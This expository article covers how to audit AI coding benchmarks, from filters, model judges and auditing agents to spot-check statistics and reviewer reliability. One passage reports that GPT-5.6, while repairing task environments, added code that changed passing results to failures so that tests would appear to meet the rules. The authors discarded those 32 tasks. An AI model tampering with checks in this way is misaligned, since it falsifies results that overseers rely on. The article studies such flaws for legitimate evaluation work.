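An engineer can usually tell whether a task description, its tests and its reference solution match by reading them together, but nobody can do this for tens of thousands of tasks. Developers therefore use simple programs and language models to search for faults, and people review only the tasks these filters flag, if any. How far to trust the results depends on what the filters check and how often they are wrong.

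### What each kind of filter can see

The filter that takes the least compute is a text-matching rule, like those in InfraDev's linter. It needs almost none and always gives the same result for the same task. In the calendar task, a rule could flag that a hidden test imports `_split_pairs`, which isn't in the description. But a rule can't find a fault that has no fixed wording, such as the unstated error for "5x".

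A model judge reads the description, the tests and usually the reference solution, and gives a verdict without running anything. It could detect that the description doesn't specify how to handle the input "5x". To decide whether that is unfair, it would need information about how the rest of the library handles bad input, which may not be in the text it receives.

An agent that can run code can look this up. It can also write a different fix for `parse_duration` and check whether that fix passes the tests.

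Some auditing agents also read the records of failed attempts. If every model fails the calendar task with the same import error, the overly strict test is easy to notice. Some faults are hard to find any other way. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a task that asked for a computer's battery percentage on a virtual machine whose power-supply folder was empty. But a failure by itself is weak evidence of a faulty task. In the same audit of five benchmarks, only 15.3% of the failing grades were wrong. Failed attempts also reveal little about weak tests and solution leaks, because these help agents pass.

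### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe a filter's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged tasks that really are faulty. Recall is the share of faulty tasks that the filter flags. Suppose a pipeline has produced 1,000 tasks and 200 of them are faulty:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 740 | 790 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

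Of the 210 tasks the filter flagged, 150 were faulty, so its precision is 71%. There were 200 faulty tasks in total, so its recall is 75%. The filter flagged 21% of all tasks, which is close to the true fault rate of 20% only because the 60 false alarms and 50 misses nearly cancel out. In general, the fault rate equals the share of tasks flagged, times precision, divided by recall. An audit that reports only how many tasks it flagged leaves out precision and recall.

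A filter's precision also depends on how many of the tasks are faulty. Suppose an earlier filter had already removed 180 of the 200 faulty tasks and none of the 800 sound ones. If the second filter still caught 75% of faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 7.5% of sound ones, it would flag 15 faulty tasks and 60 sound ones, and its precision would fall to 20%.

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because people only have to check the flagged tasks. To measure recall, they also have to find the faults that the filter missed, or get a list of faults that other people found independently.

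### What a sensitive text rule costs

The seven tasks in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) require a model to build an agent for a simulated business customer, for example one that checks supplier invoices. The data for the final scoring has to stay hidden while the model works, so the researchers used a program to search everything the model could see, including its files and the records of its work, for suspicious strings. They made the search oversensitive so that it would miss as few leaks as possible.

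It produced 348 hits. People read each one in context, and none was a real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents also use for test cases they invent themselves.

That is about 50 false alarms per task. At a minute per hit, checking seven tasks would take about six hours, which is tolerable. At the same rate, the 32,079 issue-linked tasks in SWE-rebench V2 would produce 1.6 million hits, which would take almost 27,000 hours to check. Searching only the descriptions would probably produce far fewer hits, because Srivastava and colleagues also searched long records of agents at work. Still, a rule this sensitive makes sense only if the set is small or an automated check can sort the hits.

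The 348 false alarms don't rule out leaks, either. For example, the instruction "Find every number-and-unit pair and add them up" reveals the algorithm for the calendar task but contains no suspicious phrase.

### Judges that only read

BenchGuard sends a model a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings in a single call, and prompts it to check each part against the others and merge any findings that one fix would resolve. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instruction names `ecg_1000hz.csv` as the file to analyse, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Several rounds of human review had missed the mismatch.

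Tu and colleagues measured recall on 50 bioinformatics tasks from another benchmark, BixBench. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks to address 24 separate issues. A finding counts as a partial match if it points to the right area but not the exact problem.

| Judge | Issues matched exactly (of 24) | Matched exactly or partly | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
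| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five together | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

Using all five models instead of the best one cut the number of issues without an exact match from 11 to 4. It also produced nearly eight findings per task, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took less than an hour to review the 272 findings that matched no expert revision. They considered 24 of these strong candidates for real faults, and merging duplicates left only five distinct problems. Most of the other findings were minor clarifications or warnings about scoring and data conventions.

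The experts also missed some faults. In one task, the reference program silently drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. All five models flagged this, but the experts did not change it in their revision.

A recall of 20 out of 24 for less than $15 is impressive, but it may not carry over to bug-fixing tasks. The BixBench tasks are questions about data, and everything needed to judge one fits in a single prompt. In a large software project, whether a test is fair may depend on a convention found in a file that was left out of the prompt. Tu and colleagues leave such tasks to future work.

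The BenchGuard paper reports similar figures for ScienceAgentBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 identified 10 of 12 known defects. But BenchGuard had already found those 12 defects, and the benchmark's developers had then confirmed them. The result shows that the tool can find the same defects again, but not how many others it missed.

Tu and colleagues also had a coding agent audit ProgramBench, where a model wrote most of the tests. The agent reported 114 likely faults in 45 of the 200 tasks, 26 of them severe. The maintainers confirmed some of these but hadn't finished checking the rest, so the agent's precision is unknown.

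In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) directly compared reading with execution as ways to find mistakes. Models translated programming-contest problems into formal specifications, which define in logical terms which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. For example, a problem might ask for the leftmost position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. The correct answer is 1, counting from zero. A specification that allows any position containing a 20 is wrong, and running it on the answer 3 exposes the mistake because it accepts that answer.

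Agarwal and colleagues ran the specifications on the official contest tests and on inputs contestants had written to break each other's programs. They also had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications by reading them. It accepted 49 (26%) of the 191 that running them had shown to be wrong.

Comparing a specification with a problem statement resembles comparing hidden tests with a task description, so the miss rate may be similar there. Contest problems are short and complete, though, which should make them easier to judge than a change to a large project. On the other hand, GPT-5.3-Codex was judging its own work, and another model might have caught more. The 26% also reflects only recall, so it doesn't show how often the model rejected correct specifications.

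### Agents that run code and read attempts

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues built an agent called Auto Benchmark Audit and ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent has one mode that inspects only the files that define a task and another that also reads records of earlier attempts and their test results.

For a list of faults that other people had found, Wang and colleagues turned to Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had proposed fixes for 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four with routine fixes and divided the rest into 21 separate issues. They then audited the benchmark with access to earlier attempts:

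| Measure | Exact matches only | Including partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, against the maintainers' 21 issues | 14 of 21 (67%) | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Precision, against the same issues | 14 of 24 (58%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Precision on seven other flagged tasks, checked by hand | 8 of 11 (73%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The 58% is a lower bound, because a real fault that the maintainers hadn't fixed counts as a false alarm. The recall figure may be too high, because it leaves out faults that neither the maintainers nor the agent noticed. It is also based on only 21 issues, so sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from about 45% to 83%.

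Wang and colleagues also checked samples of the agent's more serious findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73% of 56 findings from 12 benchmarks where the agent hadn't seen any attempts, and 92% of 25 findings from SWE-bench Verified, where it had access to attempts. The samples come from different benchmarks, so the difference doesn't show how much the attempts helped.

In a comparison on eight benchmarks, the share of tasks in which the agent reported a major fault was 8.5 percentage points higher on average when it could read attempts than when it had only the files. Of the major faults it reported with attempts, it had rated only 53% as major from the files alone. Wang and colleagues call this overlap substantial, but an audit without attempts would have missed or underrated the other 47%. The agent was better at spotting ambiguous metadata and leaked tests when it had only the files,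 so both modes are worth running.

Exploring the files seems to have helped less than seeing attempts. Using the same model, Auto Benchmark Audit exactly matched 15 of 24 BixBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. Both matched 19 when partial matches are counted. However, those tasks give an agent little to explore, and exploring might help more in a big repository.

An auditor that reads failed attempts also has to decide whether the rejected code was correct, and models are poor at this. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models finished implementations to review. Half were wrong, and each wrong one had a correct counterpart that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, and in at least 94% of reviews they ran tests that exercised the code. They were still right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

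Some reviewers accepted nearly every implementation, and others rejected too many correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40% of the wrong ones but rejected 58% of the correct ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports a similar spread among models judging customer-service conversations, where GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failures and GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the successes.

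The 53% is far too pessimistic an estimate of how well models judge tasks. Models had submitted the wrong implementations as finished, usually after testing them, so most of the obvious mistakes were already gone. The reviewers also didn't have the hidden tests, which a task auditor can read. The result applies more directly to pipelines in which a model decides whether code is right or wrong without outside confirmation, as InfraDev's test writer does whenever it writes an adversarial patch.

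The three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of those by other models, which is a reason to use a judge from a different model family.

Cuadron and Gupta's audit of their own task descriptions is more direct evidence. Three models checked the descriptions against the tests and could also consult the project's code. Of 6,688 descriptions, GLM-5.2 judged 10.6% insufficient, Claude Fable 5 12.0% and GPT-5.6 21.5%. A developer who used only one of these models could therefore get an apparent fault rate twice as high as with another.

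After all three models had accepted every remaining description, the evaluation runs still exposed unfair tests in 14 of the last 294 chains. In each case, a model passed a test when it built on the developers' earlier code but failed it when it built on its own. The test evidently depended on details of how the developers had written an earlier step that no description mentioned.

Running code is a reliable check only if the agents being checked can't tamper with the result. GPT-5.6 had repaired many of the environments for these chains, and a later audit flagged 32 for manipulation. Some contained code that changed a passing result to a failure, so that a new test would appear to fail on the old code, as the rules required. Cuadron and Gupta discarded all 32 and moved the grader to a separate container.

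### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's July 2026 audit combined most of these methods with a large human review. An automated filter first examined the descriptions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task with access to its repository and environment. They could run the tests, study earlier attempts and check whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision.

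In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to simply adopt it. They escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

| | Tasks | Share of all 731 | Share of the 286 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% | 100% |
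| Judged broken in the agent-assisted review | 200 | 27.4% | 69.9% |
| Judged broken by the engineers | 249 | 34.1% | 87.1% |

OpenAI's headline estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts. The last column gives the filter's precision, which is 70% according to the agent-assisted review and 87% according to the engineers. If the engineers were right, the agent-assisted review missed at least 49 broken tasks. But the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and OpenAI doesn't mention mixing in sound tasks as a control. People who expect to find a fault may be quicker to see one, so 87% could be somewhat too high.

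The engineers and the agents agreed less about what was wrong with the tasks. OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified descriptions, weak tests and misleading descriptions. The categories the engineers chose overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, and the engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task.

The engineers and the agent-assisted review differed most on weak tests. The engineers chose these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-assisted review did so for 4.1% (about 30). One likely reason is that a weak test lets an attempt pass, so there is no failure to investigate as there is with an overly strict test. The four categories didn't include solution leaks.

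Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit measured the filter's precision but not its recall. If 5% of those tasks were broken, the number of broken tasks would rise by 22 to 271, their share of all tasks would rise from 34% to about 37%, and the filter's recall would be 92%. If 10% were broken, the share would be about 40% and the recall 85%.

There is some reason to expect faults among the 445, particularly weak tests. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges flagged 35% of the same public tasks just for having tests that demand more than the description states. If many of those tasks are missing from OpenAI's list, the true share of broken tasks could be well above 34%. If the engineers had also reviewed a random sample of the unflagged tasks, OpenAI would have at least a rough estimate of how many faulty tasks its filter missed.

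## What can a human spot check establish?

In a spot check, people inspect a random sample of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks and use the share of faulty ones as an estimate for the whole set. The estimate can be off because the sample happened to contain unusually many or few faulty tasks, and the likely size of that error is easy to calculate. The usual calculation doesn't account for faults the reviewers overlooked, or for tasks having been picked in a way that favoured faulty ones.

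### How precise is a sample?

Suppose reviewers draw 50 tasks at random from a set of several thousand and find solution leaks in two of them. They would estimate a leak rate of 4%, but another random 50 could easily have included no tasks with leaks, or four. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true rate for about 95% of possible samples.

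The formula in most introductory textbooks, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of tasks checked. For 2 out of 50, it gives −1.4% to 9.4%, although a leak rate can't be negative. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the share of Wald intervals containing the true value is erratic, and that the textbooks' advice on when to trust them is misleading. One of the two alternatives they recommend for small samples is the Wilson interval:

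(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Wald formula calculates the sampling error as if the observed share were the true rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share. If a developer finds leaks in 2 of 50 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) runs from 1.1% to 13.5%, which is too wide to tell whether the problem is minor or serious.

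The precision of a spot check depends almost entirely on how many tasks people check. Checking 50 tasks from a set of 120,000 is nearly as informative as checking 50 from a set of 1,000. A rule such as "review 1% of the tasks" therefore gives a useful estimate for the larger set, where people check 1,200 tasks, but a very imprecise one for the smaller set, where they check 10.

### When reviewers find nothing

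If a share p of all tasks leak, a sample of n tasks contains no leaks with probability (1 − p)^n and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a leak rate of 2% and a sample of 50, the chance of at least one leak is 64%, so even reviewers who never make a mistake would find no leaks 36% of the time. A model judge found explicit solutions in 2.4% of SWE-rebench V2's generated descriptions. At that rate, a sample of 50 would contain none about 30% of the time.

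The same formula gives an upper bound on the rate after a clean sample. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the sample size. For 50 tasks this is 5.8%, so finding no leaks in 50 tasks is compatible with a leak in about one task in 17. A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the sample size and gives 6%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, prefers a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the bound for 50 clean tasks rises to 8.8%.

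| Tasks checked | Upper bound if none leak | Chance of missing a 2% leak rate entirely | 95% interval if 4% of the sample leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 1.1–13.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% | 1.6–9.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.0–7.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 2.6–6.1% |

Reviewers need to check 149 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak when the leak rate is 2%. To bring the 95% upper bound on the leak rate below 1%, they need to check 299 tasks and find no leaks. Common faults are easier to find. If a fifth of the tasks were underspecified, a sample of 50 would include none of them only about once in 70,000 tries.

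A clean sample also means little if the reviewers could not have seen the fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero adverse effects: how thorough the search was, and how many patients it covered and for how long. The first question applies to leaks as well. Reviewers who read only the task descriptions would never find a copy of the fix in a container's Git history, however many tasks they read.

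### Three published checks

Published human checks differ in almost everything that affects how to interpret their results. In *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed finished tasks. In *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the candidates for a benchmark called SkillGenBench and kept the good ones.

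| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Reviewers | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeBench | Number not given; six of 20 programming languages | 6 professional annotators | After filtering | 87.6% valid |
| CreativeBench | 300 of 1,859 | 3 master's students in computer science | After filtering | 89.1% valid |
| SkillGenBench | 678 candidates | Number not given | During filtering | 187 kept (27.6%) |

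AutoCodeBench has 3,920 self-contained programming problems, which a model answers with a single piece of code rather than by editing a repository. Language models wrote every part. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote a working solution and test inputs, and a program ran the solution on those inputs to record the expected outputs. DeepSeek-V3 then turned the inputs and outputs into tests and wrote the problem description last. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, compared the tests with the description, and the pipeline discarded the problems that DeepSeek-R1 rejected.

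The annotators then judged whether the tests were correct and matched the description. They were told to assume that the description was correct, and they accepted tests that missed some edge cases, so a weak test could count as valid. The most common fault they found was an incomplete description, such as one that left out a function name the tests used or the exact message the tests required in an unusual case.

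Validity ranged from 83.5% for Python to 93.3% for Shell, and the overall figure of 87.6% is the simple average of the six languages. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for it without knowing how many tasks were checked. If the annotators checked 20 tasks per language, the interval would be roughly 81% to 92%, and with 100 per language, 85% to 90%.

CreativeBench measures whether models can find unusual solutions. GPT-4.1 built the tasks from AutoCodeBench's 196 Python problems. Some tasks combine code from different fields, and others forbid the obvious method. One task is to find the largest number of hamburgers a budget allows without using binary search, the standard method. The students reviewed random samples of 100 of the 551 tasks with a ban and 200 of the 1,308 combined tasks.

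This check used seven criteria, including whether the tests demanded anything the description omitted and whether they covered the essential edge cases. The edge-case criterion makes this check stricter than the AutoCodeBench one, so the similar results don't mean that the two benchmarks are equally good. Neither check covered solution leaks, so the percentages don't measure them.

If the 300 tasks are treated as one random sample, the Wilson interval for 89.1% is about 85–92%. But 89.1% of 300 isn't a whole number of tasks. The figure would fit 802 positive verdicts out of 900, if all three students judged every task, or some weighted averages of the two groups. An interval calculated from 900 verdicts would be about 87–91%, which is too narrow because a second and third opinion on the same task provide much less information than two more tasks.

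### Before and after filtering

The validity rate of the tasks people will use, measured after filtering, can differ widely from the rate for everything the writers produced, measured before it. In the previous section's example, 200 of 1,000 tasks were faulty, and a filter flagged 150 of them along with 60 sound ones. A spot check before filtering would find about 80% of the tasks valid. After the pipeline discarded the flagged tasks, 50 of the remaining 790 would be faulty, so a spot check would find about 94% valid, even though the writers had not improved.

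SkillGenBench's 27.6% is neither of these rates. Its tasks test whether a model can turn a code repository or a long manual into reusable instructions for another agent. Before the human review, the pipeline sent back tasks that a strong model could solve too easily and tasks that failed even with reference instructions. The reviewers then kept only candidates that met five criteria. One criterion was moderate difficulty, so they rejected sound tasks for being too easy. They also rejected tasks for other reasons, including leaked answers and vague specifications.

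The other 72.4% is therefore not a fault rate. Reviewers also sent repairable tasks back for revision instead of discarding them. The 27.6% doesn't measure how many faults remain among the 187 tasks that passed, either. Finding out would require a second check of a sample of those tasks, preferably by people who hadn't approved them.

### Samples that don't represent the set

All the formulas so far assume that every task was equally likely to be sampled. In AutoCodeBench, the annotators checked problems only in the six languages for which the pipeline wrote problems directly. The pipeline produced problems in the other 14 languages by translation, for example from Python to Julia. These make up 2,787 of the 3,920 problems (71%), and the 87.6% doesn't apply to them if translation introduced new faults, which it could have.

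The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, whose issues and tests people wrote, is a more extreme case, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for o3's inconsistent results over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked every problem they reported. The 59.4% that they found faulty break down as follows:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests that require particular implementation details | 35.5% |
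| Tests that check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One task description with missing behaviour comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The developers' pull request fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod`. The tests check all three fixes, but the task description covers only one.

The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the interval of 51–67% they would give for the whole benchmark is almost certainly wrong. The true rate of faulty tasks would be 16.4% if the other 362 tasks were all sound, or 20% if 5% of those 362 were faulty. A larger sample chosen in the same way wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the tasks were selected rather than from chance.

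A human spot check of only the tasks that a model fails will miss many weak tests and leaked solutions. It can also miss tasks that are almost impossible, because a model may pass one by remembering the solution. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled from Django's release notes that the developers had added it.

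The selection suited OpenAI's purpose of learning why models still failed, and it probably turned up far more faulty tasks than a random sample of the same size would have.

### Stratified sampling

Developers can check more of the suspicious tasks and still get a fair estimate of the overall fault rate. They divide the set into groups, called strata, check a random sample from each, and weight each group's fault rate by its share of the whole set.

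The filter from the earlier example splits the tasks into two groups, the 210 it flagged and the 790 it didn't. Suppose reviewers check 50 from each and find 36 faulty tasks in the first group and three in the second. Pooling the two samples would give 39 faulty tasks out of 100, or 39%. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all the tasks gives 0.21 × 72% + 0.79 × 6% = 19.9%, close to the true 20%.

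It is also more precise, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary random sample of 100 tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro lacked the second group.

CreativeBench sampled its two kinds of task separately, so it could have reported a rate for each and combined them into a stratified estimate. Tasks with a ban make up 30% of the benchmark and 33% of the sample, so weighting would barely change the overall rate. Separate rates would still be useful, because the pipeline produces the two kinds of task by different methods, which may fail in different ways.

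Strata also let reviewers check enough tasks from small groups. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were in Rust, a random sample of 100 would contain about five Rust tasks, too few to reveal a problem with them.

### Combining a model's labels with human ones

If a model has already judged every task, its labels can improve the human estimate even when the model is often wrong. The method, prediction-powered inference, uses the human-checked sample to measure how far the model's count is off. In the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is:

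λ × (model's fault rate on the unchecked tasks) + (human fault rate on the sample) − λ × (model's fault rate on the sample)

λ sets the weight of the model's labels. When λ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary estimate from the human labels alone. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased, because the bias is added once and subtracted once. This requires the checked tasks to be a random sample, since otherwise the model's bias on them might differ from its bias on the rest.

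Suppose people check 100 random tasks out of 1,000 and find 18 faulty. The model flags 19 of the same 100 tasks, 13 of which are among the 18. It also flags 21% of the other 900. Here is what different weights would give:

| λ | Estimated fault rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (human labels only) | 18.0% | 3.8 points |
| 0.56 | 19.1% | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 20.0% | 3.6 points |

With full weight, the model's mistakes cancel out most of the benefit of having so many labels. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) introduced a way to choose the weight λ from the data. In this example, the best value is about 0.56, and the result is as precise as a human check of roughly 156 tasks. A better model would increase this modest saving.

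If a model is biased, using its labels alone to estimate the fault rate across 30,000 tasks produces a very narrow interval around the wrong number. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) compared this simpler method with one that adds human correction on several real data sets, and the uncorrected interval missed the true value every time.

### Reviewers miss faults too

These methods all treat the human labels as correct, but some faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed review by three developers. Reviewers may miss leaked solutions even more easily, because a sentence such as "find every number-and-unit pair and add them up" looks like a helpful explanation to someone who doesn't know that the algorithm was the hard part.

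Two numbers describe how reliable reviewers are. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of sound tasks that they pass. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both kinds of error in 1978, for medical screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that the observed rate is a mixture of true detections and false alarms:

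observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers report leaks in 4% of tasks, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99%. The corrected rate is 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5.1%. Among 10,000 tasks, that would mean about 508 leaks. The reviewers would catch 305 of these and wrongly flag 95 clean tasks, for the 400 reported. The reported rate is only about 1.1 percentage points too low, even though reviewers miss 40% of leaks, because the false alarms offset nearly half of the misses.

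When faults are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. With the same 4% observed and 60% sensitivity, it changes as follows:

| Specificity | Corrected leak rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% |
| 99% | 5.1% |
| 98% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 1.8% |
| 96% | 0% |

If specificity is below 96%, the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed error rates don't fit the observation. Reviewers would have to check many sound tasks to tell a specificity of 99% from one of 97%. If they wrongly flagged one of 100 sound tasks, the 95% interval for their specificity would run from about 94.6% to 99.8%, which covers every row of the table except the top one.

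Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same difficulty. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. In a separate study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for those error rates lowered the estimated HIV rate to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the rate.

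Studies that apply the correction to language models have the same problem. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were below zero because the specificity was estimated from three labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 calibration examples per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

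A developer can measure its reviewers' sensitivity by planting leaks in sound tasks and mixing those tasks into the sample without telling the reviewers. The share of tasks with planted leaks doesn't have to match the real leak rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of positive cases in the calibration data from 30% to 70%, and the average bias of the corrected rate stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Half of the calibration tasks could therefore contain leaks, even if real leaks are rare.

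The planted leaks have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If the reference solution is simply pasted into a description, reviewers will catch nearly all the leaks, and the study will overestimate how well they catch subtle hints. More generally, Edwards and colleagues say that the error rates must carry over from the calibration data to the main study, and they consider the lack of suitable data perhaps the biggest obstacle to using the correction.

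For some faults, nobody can plant a clear case. For example, reviewers have to judge whether a careful programmer could infer the error for "5x" in the calendar task, and there is no certain answer to compare their judgements with. Medicine has the same problem when no test for a disease is fully reliable, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers methods for handling it. Without a certain answer, the best available evidence is usually how often independent reviewers agree.

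### How much agreement proves

The share of tasks on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because they will agree on most tasks if faults are rare. Suppose each reviewer flags 5 of 100 tasks for leaks, but only two tasks are flagged by both. They agree on 94 tasks, but they would have agreed on an average of 90.5 if each had picked five tasks at random.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. Here kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is low because both reviewers flagged only two of the eight tasks that either of them flagged.

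The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many leaks both reviewers missed. If all the flags are correct and the reviewers work independently, the second reviewer's five leaks are a sample of all the leaks. The first reviewer caught two of those five, or 40%, so the first reviewer's own five leaks would be about 40% of the total. That puts the total at about 12 or 13, compared with the eight that the two found together. In practice, both reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle leaks, so the real number could be higher. High agreement doesn't rule this out, because two reviewers who never open the container will both report that it has no leaks.

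When reviewers disagree, the rule for settling it can change the reported rate more than sampling error does. Take a set in which 5.1% of tasks leak, and three reviewers who each have the 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity from before and make their mistakes independently:

| A task counts as leaking if | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer flags it | 93.6% | 97.0% | 7.6% |
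| At least two reviewers flag it | 64.8% | 99.97% | 3.3% |

OpenAI's 2024 review used the most severe of three ratings, which is close to the first rule. This works well for removing bad tasks, because a wrong flag removes only one sound task, but it overstates the fault rate.

Agreement is evidence only if the reviewers work independently, and often they don't. In the AutoCodeBench check, the annotators saw DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdict beside each problem. The same model had already approved the problems during filtering, so if it had missed a fault then, it would probably give the annotators a persuasive argument that the problem was fine. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges the same weakness in its labelling form, which showed the model's verdict and so drew people towards it. The research team that built CreativeBench checked the students' annotations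 every day and gave them feedback, which may have prevented careless errors but also made the students' judgements less independent of the team.

None of the reports on these checks includes how often the reviewers agreed about validity. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between human and automatic rankings, but those rankings are of how creative the solutions are.

### What a report should state

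A percentage of valid tasks means little without the number of tasks checked and a confidence interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations graded by a model usually give a single figure with no interval. The human checks of AutoCodeBench and CreativeBench also give a single figure with no interval.

The report should also say how the developer chose the tasks and whether it did so before or after filtering. If some groups had a higher chance of selection, the report should give the rate and the number of tasks for each. Readers also need the exact question the reviewers were asked and a list of what the reviewers could open, since that determines which faults they could have found. Separate counts for each type of fault are more useful than one validity rate, because leaks and weak tests make a benchmark too easy, while underspecified tasks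 and overly strict tests make it unfairly hard.

A report should state how many reviewers judged each task, whether they saw a model's verdict first, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If the developer planted faults to test the reviewers, the report should include the results. It should also give the uncorrected rate alongside any corrected one.

A report on a set of calendar-style tasks might cover all of this in a short paragraph: "After filtering, we drew 200 of the 3,000 remaining tasks at random. Two engineers, who had not seen the model's verdicts, separately read each description and reference solution and searched the container. They looked for any way to get all or part of the answer without working it out. A third engineer settled disagreements. We found leaks in 8 tasks (4%, 95% interval 2.0–7.7%). The same procedure caught 12 of 20 leaks we had planted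 in other tasks, so the true rate may be higher."

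## How much human work does a sound benchmark still need?

A spot check estimates how many tasks are faulty, but someone still has to find those tasks and decide whether to repair or discard each one. Dan and colleagues did this for all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and released the result in October 2026 as SWE-Bench Pro V2. Their report is unusually specific about which work models did and which work people did.

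People had checked these tasks before, since Deng and colleagues had a professional software engineer review every one and confirm that it was solvable.

### Three rounds of repairs

The repair team started with 40 container images, some of which held leaked test files. A model then audited all 731 tasks and flagged 387. Engineers revised the flagged tasks and re-ran the audit until about 700 of the full set passed.

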